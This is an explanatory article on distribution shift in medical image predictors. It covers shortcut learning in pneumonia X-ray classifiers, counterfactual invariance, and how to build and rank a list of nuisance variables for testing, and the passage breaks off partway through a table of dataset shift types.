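# Listing the invariances a predictor should have, and using causal reasoning to predict how it performs when its inputs change

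## Why a predictor fails when irrelevant parts of its input change

A predictor is a trained model that maps an input, such as an image or a text, to a prediction of a label, such as a diagnosis. Developers usually measure its accuracy on held-out cases from the same source as the training data, which often overestimates its accuracy on data from elsewhere. Other hospitals, for example, use different scanners, see different patients and store images in different formats. Any difference between the training data and the data the predictor is used on is a distribution shift. Many shifts involve things that should not affect the prediction, such as the make of the scanner. One practical remedy is to list these things, work out how each relates to the label, and use the list to test the predictor, forecast its performance and train it. The reasoning comes from causal inference, the part of statistics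 that studies the effects of changing something.

### A pneumonia predictor that could tell hospitals apart

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) tested whether a predictor trained on chest X-rays from some hospitals also works at others, which to their knowledge nobody had yet checked. They collected 158,323 X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the Indiana University network. They trained a convolutional network, a standard kind of image classifier, on NIH and Mount Sinai images together, then tested it on new images from those two hospitals and on images from Indiana. They measured its AUC (also written AUROC), the probability that a predictor ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect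 ranking gives 1. The network's AUC was 0.931 on the new images from the two training hospitals and 0.815 on the images from Indiana.

The AUC of 0.931 is higher than the network's results within each hospital, 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH, because pneumonia prevalence differed between the hospitals. Of the Mount Sinai images, 34.2% had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at NIH. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without using any information about the lungs, therefore gives an AUC of 0.861. A separate network that Zech and colleagues trained to identify the hospital from the image was correct for 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images.

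They then tested the explanation by building training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% and varied how the pneumonia cases were split between the two hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate in training data (NIH / Mount Sinai) | AUC on new NIH and Mount Sinai images | AUC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
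| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia in the training data, the better the network scored at the hospitals it was trained on, but its Indiana score was lower with every unbalanced training set than with the balanced one. The Indiana scores are imprecise, since only 39 images there showed pneumonia, and their confidence intervals overlap. The original pooled network did better at Indiana (0.815) than networks trained on NIH alone (0.725) or Mount Sinai alone (0.756). With the natural data, then, the main problem was that the internal score of 0.931 far overstated how well the network would do at Indiana.

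This outcome is unsurprising because ordinary training, which textbooks call empirical risk minimisation (ERM), picks the predictor with the smallest average error on the pooled training data, whatever features it uses. A hazy patch in the lung lowers the error, but so does the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left and right, if each hospital has its own style of token. A facility code that scanner software stamps in the corner, the opening example in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026), would work too. The token and the code are shortcuts, meaning that they predict the label in the training data only because of how patients, hospitals and datasets happened to be combined.

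The problem persists in newer work. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) tested two classifiers trained on NIH images at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. The convolutional network's ability to rank images with a finding above those without it mostly held up. Its average AUC over eight findings fell from 0.857 at NIH to 0.824 at Stanford, and over ten findings it rose from 0.829 to 0.893 in Hanoi, where the labels were cleaner. Its decisions held up much less well. With the alarm threshold tuned at NIH, the network caught 42.4% of edema cases (fluid in the lungs) at NIH but only 0.8% at Stanford. Heatmaps of the image regions that influenced the network barely helped to spot its errors.

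An external test like this can show whether a predictor works on new data, but not why. The Stanford patients were older than the NIH patients, and far more of their images were taken front to back. Radiologists also labeled the Stanford images by consensus, whereas software extracted the NIH labels from written reports. Because all of these things changed at once, separating their effects requires a way to describe what influences what.

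### Causes, interventions and counterfactuals for one chest X-ray

Suppose a predictor detects pneumonia from a chest X-ray. Let X be the image, Y whether the patient has pneumonia, and Z the scanner. A causal graph uses arrows to show which variables directly influence which. Here one arrow runs from Y to X, because infected lungs look different, and another from Z to X, because scanners differ in contrast and noise. No arrow runs from Z to Y, because the scanner does not cause pneumonia. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, point out that leaving an arrow out is as strong an assumption as drawing one. Z is a nuisance variable, meaning that it affects the input but the analyst thinks it should not affect the prediction.

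Scanner and pneumonia can still be associated in the data through confounding or selection. In confounding, a common cause produces the association. For example, very sick patients are more likely both to have pneumonia and to be X-rayed at the bedside with a portable machine. Zech and colleagues found a similar pattern within Mount Sinai. The wards and the emergency department used machines from different makers, their pneumonia rates were 41.1% and 32.8%, and a network identified the department correctly for every test image. In selection, the association comes from which cases entered the dataset. Mount Sinai contributed mostly bedside scans of inpatients and Indiana only outpatients, so pooling their data would link hospital to disease even if neither hospital affected patients' risk of pneumonia.

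Researchers also call a feature a shortcut when it is a consequence of the label. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, and the drain shows on the X-ray. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) cite an earlier finding that a network trained on NIH images to detect collapsed lungs scored an AUC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without. (Their own test of a newer medical model, MedCLIP, showed a much smaller gap, 0.840 against 0.812.) The association between drains and collapsed lungs may well hold in every hospital, so a predictor that relies on it could pass external tests and still miss untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis. An analyst may therefore want a predictor to ignore a feature even when its link with the label is stable.

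An intervention sets a variable to some value, regardless of what would normally determine it. If a hospital assigned patients to scanners by lottery, sickness would no longer be linked to which scanner a patient got, and any remaining difference between the two sets of images would come from the scanners. Interventions concern groups, while a counterfactual concerns a single case, such as how one patient's image would have looked if the technician had used the other machine that morning and the patient's lungs had been the same. Nobody can observe that image, because the patient was scanned on only one machine at that moment, so any claim about it relies on assumptions about how the image came about.

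The direction of causation between image and label also matters. A task is causal when the input influences the label and anticausal when the label influences the input. Castro and colleagues tell the two apart by imagining that the image was edited digitally before anyone produced the label. If the label could have come out differently, the image causes the label. A tumour outline that a doctor draws on a scan would change, so predicting outlines is a causal task. A biopsy result would not change, so predicting biopsy results from photographs of skin is anticausal.

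The causal direction of the pneumonia task is less clear than it looks. If Y is the patient's true condition, the task is anticausal. But the labels in Zech and colleagues' data came from reports that radiologists wrote after looking at the image, which suggests the task is causal. The radiologists may also have seen blood tests, which makes the direction less clear again. Castro and colleagues accept that such cases may have no single right answer and ask analysts to state their assumption. In what follows, Y is the true condition and the task is anticausal.

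### Counterfactual invariance

Invariance means that a prediction stays the same when some named thing changes. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) made this precise for the case of one nuisance variable. Write X(z) for the input as it would have been had Z taken the value z, with everything that Z does not influence held fixed. For a predictor f, counterfactual invariance to Z is the condition that

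f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)), whichever two values z and z′ we compare.

This means the predictor would give the same case the same prediction if Z had been different. If it gives a patient a 0.62 chance of pneumonia from an image taken on scanner A, it must also give 0.62 for the image that scanner B would have produced of the same chest. The paper's example is a sentiment predictor, whose score should not change when somebody changes the gender of a sentence's subject. Making such an edit and recording the change in the output is called a stress test, and practitioners ran stress tests well before this definition existed.

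The formula does not require a predictor's average score to be the same in two hospitals. A predictor that classified every lung correctly could be invariant to the scanner and still give higher scores on average at Mount Sinai than at NIH, because a larger share of Mount Sinai patients had pneumonia. Forcing the averages to match would make it less accurate.

In another respect the demand is strict, because it applies to each case. Some researchers use a looser version, distributional invariance, which requires only that the overall distribution of predictions stay the same. *AI Alignment in Medical Imaging* (2025) describes both versions. If a change of scanner moved half the patients from 0.2 to 0.8 and the other half from 0.8 to 0.2, the distribution would be identical, but every patient's prediction would have changed. For a doctor treating one patient, the case-by-case version is the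 relevant one.

Invariance is also no guarantee of usefulness. A predictor that outputs 0.1 for everybody is invariant to everything.

### Why causes have anything to do with invariance

A small example from Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, makes the connection visible. Suppose a quantity X₁ causes Y, and Y causes X₂:

- Y = X₁ + noise, where X₁ and the noise both have variance σ²
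- X₂ = Y + noise, where the noise has variance 1

Suppose we collect data in two settings, one with σ² = 10 and one with σ² = 20. Regressing Y on its cause X₁ gives a coefficient of 1 in both. Regressing Y on its effect X₂ gives about 0.95 in the first setting and 0.98 in the second. Regressing on both puts most of the weight on X₂, because X₂ tracks Y more closely than X₁ does, but that weight also changes, from 0.91 to 0.95. Using X₂ lowers the error within either setting. But if something interferes with X₂ and sets it to a million, the predictor that uses X₂ forecasts a Y of nearly a million. The predictor that uses only X₁ performs as before, because the rule by which X₁ produces Y has stayed the same throughout.

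The economist Trygve Haavelmo wrote in 1944 about "autonomous" equations, which stay the same when somebody replaces another equation in the system. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) brought this idea to machine learning in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*. They assumed that the mechanism that turns a cause into its effect is independent of how often each cause occurs. For example, cells in different species cut and join genetic messages with much the same machinery, even though their genomes differ. So when a model predicts an effect from its cause, a change in the mix of inputs gives no reason to expect the probability of the label given the input to change. Schölkopf and colleagues also warned that a model fitted to limited data may still do badly on kinds of input that were rare in training.

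In an anticausal task, how images look given the disease stays fixed, while the probability of disease given the image changes with prevalence. Suppose, to make up some numbers, that a hazy patch appears in 80% of patients with pneumonia and 10% of those without, at every hospital. By Bayes' rule, the correct probability of pneumonia given the patch is 81% at Mount Sinai, where prevalence is 34.2%, and 9% at NIH, where it is 1.2%.

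Sensitivity, the share of true cases that a predictor catches, depends only on how the images of sick patients look, so a change in prevalence cannot affect it. The fall in edema sensitivity at Stanford from 42.4% to 0.8% must therefore come from a difference in how edema patients' images look or in what the labelers counted as edema.

*Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) uses invariance to look for causes. Given all the direct causes of a target, the target's distribution does not change when someone intervenes on other variables, provided nobody intervenes on the target itself. The method therefore searches for sets of variables whose relation to the target stays the same across experimental settings, and treats that stability as evidence about causes. It needs named variables, such as gene activity levels.

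In the approach of Veitch and colleagues, the analyst names a Z that should not matter instead of trying to discover the causes of Y, which in an anticausal task would not be in the image anyway. The analyst then asks what properties a predictor that ignores Z must have, and when ignoring Z helps on new data. The answers depend on whether the task is causal or anticausal, and on whether confounding or selection links Z to Y.

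### Why write a list instead of drawing the whole graph

In principle, a graph of every cause of an image would show which features are safe. Drawing such a graph may be feasible for a table with a dozen columns, but it is not clear what the nodes would be for an image. Zech and colleagues shrank their X-rays to 224 by 224 pixels, which is still 50,176 numbers, and no single pixel causes pneumonia or results from it in any interesting sense. Arjovsky and colleagues call a meaningful causal graph "an awkward assumption" for pixels. *Causality for Machine Learning* (2020), Cloudera Fast Forward Labs' introduction to the field, describes the same difficulty in a passage that Léon Bottou reproduces in *From Causal Graphs to Causal Invariance*.

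An analyst could add hidden variables between the causes and the pixels, such as heart size, depth of breath, posture, exposure, compression and the tilt of the patient's shoulder. Naming them all would be an enormous job, and nobody could be sure the list was complete. Veitch and colleagues' definition makes this unnecessary, because specifying an invariance to Z requires only how Z relates to the input and to the label. If Z is the scanner, the graph has three nodes (scanner, image and label), plus a common cause or a selection step if there is one. A radiographer could check it in a few minutes. Castro and colleagues do advise drawing a full causal diagram, but theirs describes how a dataset came about and treats the whole image as one node, so it is compatible with a list of invariances.

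A list of invariances covers only the changes somebody thought of. The emergency department at Mount Sinai stored its images with the colours inverted, so that air appeared white. Zech and colleagues noticed this only when they went through images by hand, after their network had separated the departments perfectly. An entry that is too narrow can also give false reassurance. Blanking out the metal token would not have hidden the hospital, because on average 36 of the 49 regions into which they divided an NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% confidence. "Scanner and image processing" is closer to what is needed than "side marker" alone, though it is harder to vary in a test.

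An analyst can instead let an algorithm find stable features by comparing several environments (separate sources of data, such as hospitals or years). This removes the need to list the invariances but requires suitably varied data. An analyst with images from only one or two hospitals and access to a good radiographer will often do better by writing the list.

### The steps in order

The work then has six steps. Their order matters mainly because the causal judgement has to come before training, since a predictor that learns to ignore something informative about the disease gets worse.

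1. List the ways the input may change between training and use, and write beside each one how the prediction should behave.
2. Decide, from how each change relates to the label, whether the prediction should really ignore it. Scanner make is an easy case. Patient age is not, because age affects both the look of the chest and the risk of disease.
3. Test an existing predictor by changing one listed thing at a time and recording how far its predictions move.
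4. Predict how well the predictor will perform under each change, before anyone uses it.
5. Train a new predictor to ignore the changes that should not matter, if the tests show that the old one does not.
6. Check the forecasts against data from a hospital that played no part in the earlier steps.

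## Writing the list of changes

Software engineers often test a program by writing down how its output should respond to certain inputs, without looking at the code. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) applies this practice to text predictors with a method called CheckList. The tester fills in a grid whose rows are abilities the task requires, such as handling negation, and whose columns are three types of test. A minimum functionality test uses simple cases with known answers. Invariance tests and directional tests are both stress tests, which edit an input and check how the prediction responds. The prediction should stay the same in an invariance test and move in a known direction in a directional test.

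Ribeiro and colleagues tested Google's commercial sentiment predictor in November 2019. Part of their grid is below, with the percentage of cases the predictor failed.

| Ability | Minimum functionality | Invariance | Directional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 15.0% | 16.2% | 34.6% |
| Handling names | 0.0% | 20.8% | no test |
| Negation | 76.4% | no test | no test |

The 20.8% comes from replacing place names in tweets to airlines, for example Cuba with Canada. The 34.6% comes from adding phrases such as "You are lame", which made the predicted sentiment noticeably more positive.

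There is some evidence that a written list helps people find faults. Ribeiro and colleagues gave 18 practitioners two hours to test a predictor that judges whether two questions mean the same thing. Six worked unaided and found an average of 2.2 serious faults each. Six received short descriptions of the abilities to test and found 5.5. The other six also had tools for generating test cases and found 6.2, so most of the gain came from the list. The groups were small and the participants rated the severity of their own findings, although a separate rater gave nearly identical results.

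### What an entry records

For images, the rows of the grid become changes, such as a different scanner. Each entry should record five things:

- the variable that may change
- its range in the training data and in the place where the predictor will work
- how the prediction should behave when the variable changes
- whether the data include the variable, and how reliably
- why the variable is associated with the label in the training data, and how that may differ elsewhere

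Comparing the two ranges shows which kinds of variation will be new to the predictor. Castro and colleagues give the example of a brain tumour tool trained on research scans from a 3-tesla machine, mostly of older patients, and then used in clinics with 1.5-tesla machines. Nothing guarantees that the tool will work well on kinds of variation its training data lacked.

When an input changes, the prediction should stay the same, move with the input, or change in some other way. If it should stay the same, the entry needs a tolerance. Ribeiro and colleagues counted a failure only when the predicted class changed and its probability moved by more than 0.1. Castro and colleagues use the term equivariance for a prediction that moves with the input. For example, if a scan is rotated by ten degrees, a segmentation mask (an outline of a tumour or organ) should rotate by ten degrees too. The prediction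 may also have to change because the thing being predicted has changed, as when a patch of infection grows.

The right form can depend on how the change is made. In the question-matching task, replacing a person's name in both questions should not change the answer, but replacing it in only one should turn a matching pair into a non-matching one. Darkening a whole chest X-ray should not affect the prediction, but darkening one lung might remove the signs of disease. The entry should therefore name the variable and describe the edit.

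Which tests are possible depends on whether the data include the variable. EMBED, a public collection of 398,458 mammograms from six scanners, came with no record of skin markers, breast implants or devices such as pacemakers. It had a tag for images taken with special compression, but many of them lacked it. *Radio-opaque artefacts in digital mammography* (2024) therefore labelled 22,012 images by hand, and found breast implants in 8% and circular skin markers in more than a fifth.

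The last part, the link to the label, takes the most thought. For an anticausal task such as diagnosing pneumonia, Castro and colleagues distinguish three ways in which two datasets can differ. The disease may be more common in one (prevalence shift), it may look different in the body (manifestation shift), or the equipment may image the same body differently (acquisition shift). An entry for the scanner might read "acquisition shift; sicker patients get the portable machine at Mount Sinai, but a small clinic may use one machine for everybody". Unequal care can also create a link. Dombrowski, Prenner and Kainz (2024), in *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis*, cite evidence that Black and Hispanic patients in US emergency departments sometimes get lower-quality imaging for similar symptoms, so a blurred image may carry information about a patient's race.

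### Where the entries come from

A good starting point is Castro and colleagues' table of background facts that matter for causal reasoning about a dataset. Five of its ten attributes help settle whether the task is causal or anticausal: the field of application, the type of task, the method of labelling, the form of the labels and their reliability. The other five describe how the training data may differ from the data the predictor is used on, and supply most of the entries in the list of changes.

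"Cohort characteristics" covers who the patients are, including their age, sex and medical history. "Acquisition conditions" covers the number of sites, the device, its maker and the protocol. The header of the original image file contains much of this information, so the hospital's archive is a better source than a public copy. According to *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), most public datasets do not document exposure settings or processing. Their publishers also shrank the images and adjusted the contrast in different ways before release, which left characteristic brightness patterns.

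"Subject selection" covers who got into the dataset. Researchers often clean their data, which removes cases that the predictor will be given in use. Pedersen and colleagues, for example, dropped images from PadChest, a Spanish chest X-ray collection, when the label was "suboptimal study", "exclude" or "Unchanged". Dropping them is reasonable in an experiment, but a hospital will still produce poor images, so "image quality" belongs on the list. Castro and colleagues add that selection is harder to correct for when it depends on both the image and the diagnosis.

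The remaining attributes are the split between training and test data and the annotation process. The split matters if somebody balanced the sick and healthy cases. For the annotation process, the analyst should find out who or what produced the labels, from which information and under which policy. Some labels are proxies, such as the recorded treatment decisions used in place of the diagnosis in one study covered by *A scoping review of robustness concepts for machine learning in healthcare* (Balendran, Beji and colleagues, 2025).

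Metadata and documentation leave out local habits, so the analyst also has to talk to people. One of the 30 recommendations in *FUTURE-AI* (2025), a *BMJ* guideline agreed on by 117 experts from 50 countries, is to define the sources of data variation early. The experts rated this "highly recommended" for both research prototypes and tools in clinical use. The preprint by Lekadir, Feragen and colleagues (2023), also titled *FUTURE-AI*, suggests asking clinicians, technicians, radiologists, data and IT managers, and device vendors. It sorts the sources they may mention into three groups: differences in equipment, protocol and operator; artefacts such as motion; and context, such as worse images in emergency units or at busy times.

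Specific questions will probably uncover more changes than a request for "sources of variation". A radiographer can say when she uses the portable machine, what she does with a patient who cannot raise his arms, and which department sends images that look odd. An IT manager can say when the scanner software last changed. The Champalimaud Foundation, a research and clinical centre in Lisbon, gives the example of an MRI software update that alters image contrast and so worsens an AI tool's performance over time.

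Balendran and colleagues' review is useful for deciding whom to invite. They screened thousands of records and kept 274, from which they drew eight concepts of robustness: altered inputs, missing data, label noise, imbalanced data, feature selection, model specification, external data and domain shift, and adversarial attacks (deliberate tampering). They suggest that patients mostly notice problems in how images are taken, that operators and clinicians encounter domain shift when a tool is used in a new setting, and that developers see variation in training. A list written only by developers will probably include too few changes in how images are taken or where the tool is used.

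The eight concepts can also help check a draft list, although two of them, feature selection and model specification, concern how developers build a predictor and not the conditions in which it is used. The amount of research on a concept is a poor guide to its importance. Balendran and colleagues counted 526 combinations of speciality, data, model and concept, of which 27% involved altered inputs and only 3% imbalanced data. Yet the difference in pneumonia rates between hospitals caused much of the predictor's failure in the study by Zech and colleagues.

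*FUTURE-AI* has two limits for this purpose. Its recommendations rest on expert agreement, with no more than 5% of the experts disagreeing with any of them in the final vote, rather than on a trial showing that tools built this way do better. The experts also gave collecting information about patients and data a lower rating, "recommended", although nobody can test a predictor against a variable that wasn't recorded.

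The remaining entries come from past failures. Lekadir and colleagues mention user complaints and logs of real-world performance as sources of information about risk. A hospital's incident reports may also describe problems unrelated to AI that would degrade a predictor's performance, such as a batch of images with the left and right sides swapped. For failures elsewhere in the same speciality, *In the Picture* (Jiménez-Sánchez, Zając and colleagues, 2025) proposes a living review, a continually updated record of medical imaging datasets and the flaws that others have found in them.

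### Finding what the experts forgot

The list will miss some changes because nobody thought of them. To look for these, the analyst can train a classifier to predict something that should be irrelevant, such as the hospital or the month, from the image alone. Zech and colleagues did this and learned that their images identified the hospital almost perfectly. The analyst does not need to know in advance what differs. If the classifier can tell March from April at the same hospital, something changed, and the IT department may know what. The analyst can also train the classifier on the disease predictor's internal features to see whether they still contain this information.

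However, a successful classifier shows only that the information is present, and the disease predictor may not use it. The classifier may also be detecting a legitimate difference, such as more severe lung disease at one hospital. Because it compares only the sources the analyst has, it will miss a feature that both training hospitals share but all others lack.

In error analysis by subgroup, the analyst splits the test cases by each recorded variable, compares the error rates and then inspects the failures by eye. The main weakness is that some subgroups are too small to give a reliable error rate. In Pedersen and colleagues' PadChest test set of 21,770 images, only 82 showed a collapsed lung, and only four of those came from one of the two makes of scanner. The images from that make also had an "R" marker in the corner, so Pedersen and colleagues could not tell whether signs of a shortcut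 came from the scanner's noise or from the marker.

Subgroup analysis also depends on accurate records. For images without a collapsed lung, Pedersen and colleagues relied on drain labels that a network had generated. They checked five images and found that three labelled "no drain" did contain one. They also found wrong ages, patients with conflicting sexes, a blank grey image and a skull X-ray with lung disease labels. A table of error rates by age and sex would have shown none of these problems. Given the skull X-ray, the list could also include images that do not show a chest, an entry few experts would think of.

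Newer tools propose shortcuts automatically. Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, built one for models that take images and text and answer in words. It works as follows:

1. A second model, trained to match pictures with captions, scores how well each image in a sample fits each of about 20,000 common English words, plus some medical terms.
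2. For each word, a regression finds the direction in the audited model's internal activations that goes with a higher score.
3. The tool estimates how much a small step in that direction would change the probability of an answer such as "malignant".
4. It repeats this on resampled images and keeps the words whose effect passes a strict test for statistical significance.

Janizek and colleagues tested the method on artificial images, where they could make a model depend on a known feature such as colour or shape. The scores tracked the true effects for six of eight pairs of features. They then reversed the association between a feature and the label, so that it was negative in the training images and positive in the audit images. The method still got the direction of the feature's effect right 92% of the time. A simpler method, which only correlates words with the model's outputs, was right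 18% of the time because it reflected the associations in the audit images. This difference matters when a hospital audits a purchased model on its own patients, since the associations in their images may differ from those in the training data.

The tool failed on two pairs, both involving position, such as left versus right, so it may overlook a shortcut that depends on where something is in the image. Heatmaps are better at finding such shortcuts, but they cannot show one like overall brightness. The tool also needs access to the model's internals, which vendors often withhold, and it is unlikely to name a shortcut that has no common English word, such as a scanner's noise pattern. Its outputs are guesses, and Janizek and colleagues confirmed theirs by editing images by hand.

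### A finished list for a pneumonia classifier

Suppose a hospital wants to adopt a predictor trained on the NIH and Mount Sinai images and run it on every adult chest X-ray from its emergency department, wards and outpatient clinics. The list might look like this, with the expected behaviours provisional until the analyst has worked through the causes.

| Change | Range in use | Expected behaviour | In the data? | Link to pneumonia, and how it may differ |
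|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner | Several makers, fixed and portable | Same prediction | In original files, often missing from public copies | Sicker patients get portable machines, more often in some hospitals than others |
| View position | Back to front when standing, front to back at the bedside | Same prediction | Usually | Bedside views go with severe illness, and hospitals differ in when they use them |
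| Recorded sex | Female, male, other, missing | Same prediction | Yes, with errors | Men and women may differ in risk and in who gets an X-ray |
| Age | 18 to over 90 | May change, since risk depends on age | Yes, with errors | The age mix differs between hospitals |
| Tubes, drains and wires | None to many | Same prediction | No, needs labelling by hand | Treatment follows illness, and local practice varies |
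| Image processing | Contrast, inversion, compression, software version | Same prediction while the lungs stay readable | Rarely | Departments with different patients may process images differently |
| Side markers and printed text | Each hospital's own style | Same prediction | No, but visible | They identify the hospital and so its pneumonia rate |
| Tilt, rotation and cropping | Slight to severe | Same prediction, but any outline of the infection moves with the image | No, but easy to simulate | Very ill patients are harder to position |
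| Labelling policy | Software reading reports, one radiologist, a panel | Same prediction, though measured accuracy may change | In the dataset's documentation | Labellers differ in what they count as pneumonia |
| Pneumonia prevalence | 1.2% and 34.2% in training, unknown at the new hospital | Same ranking of patients, different probabilities | Estimated from local records | This is the frequency of the label itself |

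Unlike the changes in the other rows, the last two, to labelling policy and prevalence, can't be made by editing an image. They belong on the list because either one can change the predictor's measured performance while every image stays the same.

Several of the other changes in the list tend to occur together. A very ill patient is likely to have a portable X-ray, taken front to back, with a tube in view and the chest at an angle. Comparing bedside images with standing ones would change all of these at once, so the list should note which changes tend to occur together and need separate tests.

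The rows for sex and age are the least settled. Dombrowski and colleagues argue that using such attributes can be justified when they correlate with disease risk in the patients the predictor serves, as sex does with breast cancer. To decide for pneumonia, the analyst would need local figures on how risk varies with sex and age.

### Ranking the entries

Ten entries are more than many teams can test thoroughly. Lekadir and colleagues recommend prioritizing risks by their likelihood, rated from "very likely" to "rare", and their consequences. For this list, likelihood means the chance that the new hospital will differ from the training data in the variable itself or in its link with pneumonia. The consequences depend on what the errors do to patients, how many patients they affect and whether anybody would notice.

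It also depends on how the hospital uses the predictor. If the predictor only sorts the queue of images that radiologists will read anyway, a missed case means a delay. If the hospital lets it clear images without a radiologist, a missed case may go untreated.

Under the second use, tubes and drains would come first, because they are certain to vary and a predictor that relies on them misses untreated patients. Scanner and view position come next, because outpatients with pneumonia would similarly lack the signs of a bedside X-ray. Image processing should also rank high. A software update may not happen in any given month, but it could affect every patient at once with no visible sign. Prevalence is almost certain to differ, and ignoring it could make the alarm threshold useless, but the hospital can correct for it fairly easily once it has counted its cases. Side markers rank lower if the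 hospital can mask them, although masking will not hide everything that identifies the hospital.

Rankings can conflict with other aims. Lekadir and colleagues give the example of collecting personal attributes, which helps a team find bias but makes it easier to re-identify patients. A low-ranked entry should stay on the list with its rating, because the rating may rise if the use or equipment changes.

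### Why the list stays open

No test can show that the list is complete, because every search for gaps relies on something the analyst already has, such as a recorded variable or a set of words. Ribeiro and colleagues call their list of abilities a starting point. After testing Microsoft's sentiment predictor themselves, they spent about five hours with the team responsible for it. The team had already tested the predictor extensively and added examples to its benchmarks whenever anybody found a fault, but it still found many new faults. It also thought of tests that Ribeiro and colleagues had not, such as hashtags like "#IHateYou" and implied negation like "I wish it was good".

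Hospitals also change after the analyst has finished, so the list needs a date, the names of its contributors, and someone responsible for adding entries after each incident or equipment purchase. The analyst can reasonably stop the first round of interviews when two or three more produce nothing new. A final row for "other differences between hospitals" is also worth adding, with the expected behaviour left blank, because the analyst can estimate their effect only by testing the predictor on data from a hospital absent from its training data.

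## Deciding which changes the prediction should ignore

The expected behaviours in the pneumonia list are first guesses, and four questions help to check them:

1. Would editing the image before anyone labelled it have changed the label?
2. Does the variable Z influence the image, the label, or both?
3. Does the link between Z and the label come from confounding or from selection?
4. Does that link vary between sites?

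The analyst answers the first question once for the whole task and the other three for each entry in the list. The pneumonia list already includes the answers for the scanner, which affects the image but not the infection and is linked to the label through confounding that varies between hospitals. Confounding and selection need separate answers because a link from confounding changes when the mix of patients changes, while a link from selection changes when somebody alters the rule for entering the dataset.

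### Melanoma, tumour outlines and radiology reports

Predicting melanoma biopsy results from magnified skin photographs is an anticausal task. Castro and colleagues point out that a dataset for this task also has a selection problem. Doctors biopsy only lesions that look suspicious, so the data contain few harmless-looking lesions, but a clinic that runs the predictor on every mole will give it many of them.

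The same photographs can also be used for a causal task, predicting whether a dermatologist will write "benign", "suspicious" or "malignant" after looking at the lesion in a routine examination. An edited picture could change that judgement. Suppose the clinic buys a camera that makes lesions look darker. If the labels come from biopsies, the camera affects only the photograph, and the prediction should ignore it. If the dermatologist judged from the photograph, the camera may also have changed some labels from "benign" to "suspicious".

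Predicting tumour outlines from brain scans is still a causal task if the radiologists who draw them also know the type and stage of the cancer. That knowledge only adds an arrow from disease to outline. A predictor trained on these outlines learns how this team draws, which may differ from where the tumour really ends. "Same outline on every scanner" is therefore a doubtful entry in the list of invariances. If a better scanner shows more of the tumour, the radiologists would draw a larger outline, and the predictor should too.

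The causal direction is unclear for labels taken from radiology reports. One way to handle this is to give the disease its own node in the causal graph, separate from the label, as *No Fair Lunch* (Jones, Castro and colleagues, 2023) does. The disease influences the image, and the label is an imperfect record of the disease. The analyst can then draw the graph with and without an arrow from image to label, and check whether any entry on the list would be treated differently. The treatment of the side marker would stay the same, but the treatment of image processing might change, because a badly processed image could have led the radiologist to miss an infection.

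### Splitting the input into three parts

Z affects some features of an image but not others. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch et al., 2021) divides the input into three parts by their causal relationships to Z and Y. Its two graphs, one for causal tasks and one for anticausal tasks, both have these parts.

| Part of the input | Causal task | Anticausal task | Chest X-ray, with Z the scanner |
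|---|---|---|---|
| Z does not influence it | It influences Y | Y influences it | Where the infection is and how far it extends |
| It has no causal tie to Y | Z influences it | Z influences it | Noise in the empty corners |
| Tied to both | Z influences it, and it influences Y | Both Z and Y influence it | How clearly a faint patch stands out |

Both graphs also have a dashed line between Z and Y, which stands for confounding or selection. In the causal example, the task is to predict from the text of a product review how many readers will vote it helpful, and Z is the review's sentiment. People who review books may be more cheerful than people who review clothes, and book buyers may be more likely to vote reviews helpful. Product type is then a common cause of sentiment and votes. But sentiment also affects votes, because an enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer and more detailed review,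 which readers find more helpful.

In their anticausal example, the task is to predict a film's star rating from a review, and Z is the genre. If the dataset includes only films with at least 100 reviews, and only excellent horror films attract that many, selection links genre to rating. The text can also link them. If Adam Sandler appears in good comedies and in bad films of other kinds, his name helps predict the rating, but whether it suggests a high or low rating depends on the genre.

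Veitch and colleagues call the association between Y and Z purely spurious if

Y ⊥ X | (the part of X that Z does not influence), Z

The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of". Once we know Z and the part of the input that Z does not affect, the rest of the input adds no information about the label. Noise in the corners of an X-ray fits this definition. The visibility of a faint patch may not, because it depends on the infection as well as the scanner. A predictor that is strictly invariant to the scanner cannot use that information, even if it would be useful in every hospital. Veitch and colleagues leave the analyst to judge whether that is acceptable for a particular use.

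The scheme also assumes that the part of the image that Z does not influence is statistically unrelated to Z, apart from any link through the label. This assumption fails if, for example, older patients get the portable machine more often. Age changes the heart and lungs, so the scanner would be correlated with anatomical features it did not produce. A method that removes everything associated with the scanner would then remove some anatomy too.

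The two graphs imply different statistical patterns in the predictions, which the analyst can test for. But neither graph has an arrow from Z to Y, so neither fits a variable like age that changes the risk of disease.

### What differs between two datasets

The fourth question asks whether a link varies between sites, and it helps to know what exactly can vary. Let B be the patient's body as it really is, which nobody observes directly. The probability of seeing a given combination of body, image and label is a product of three factors:

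- causal task: P(B) × P(X | B) × P(Y | X)
- anticausal task: P(Y) × P(B | Y) × P(X | B)

Each of the five shifts that Castro and colleagues define is a change in one factor.

| Shift | Task | Factor that moves | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | Causal | P(B) | Older patients, other diets | Often none, if the training data cover such patients |
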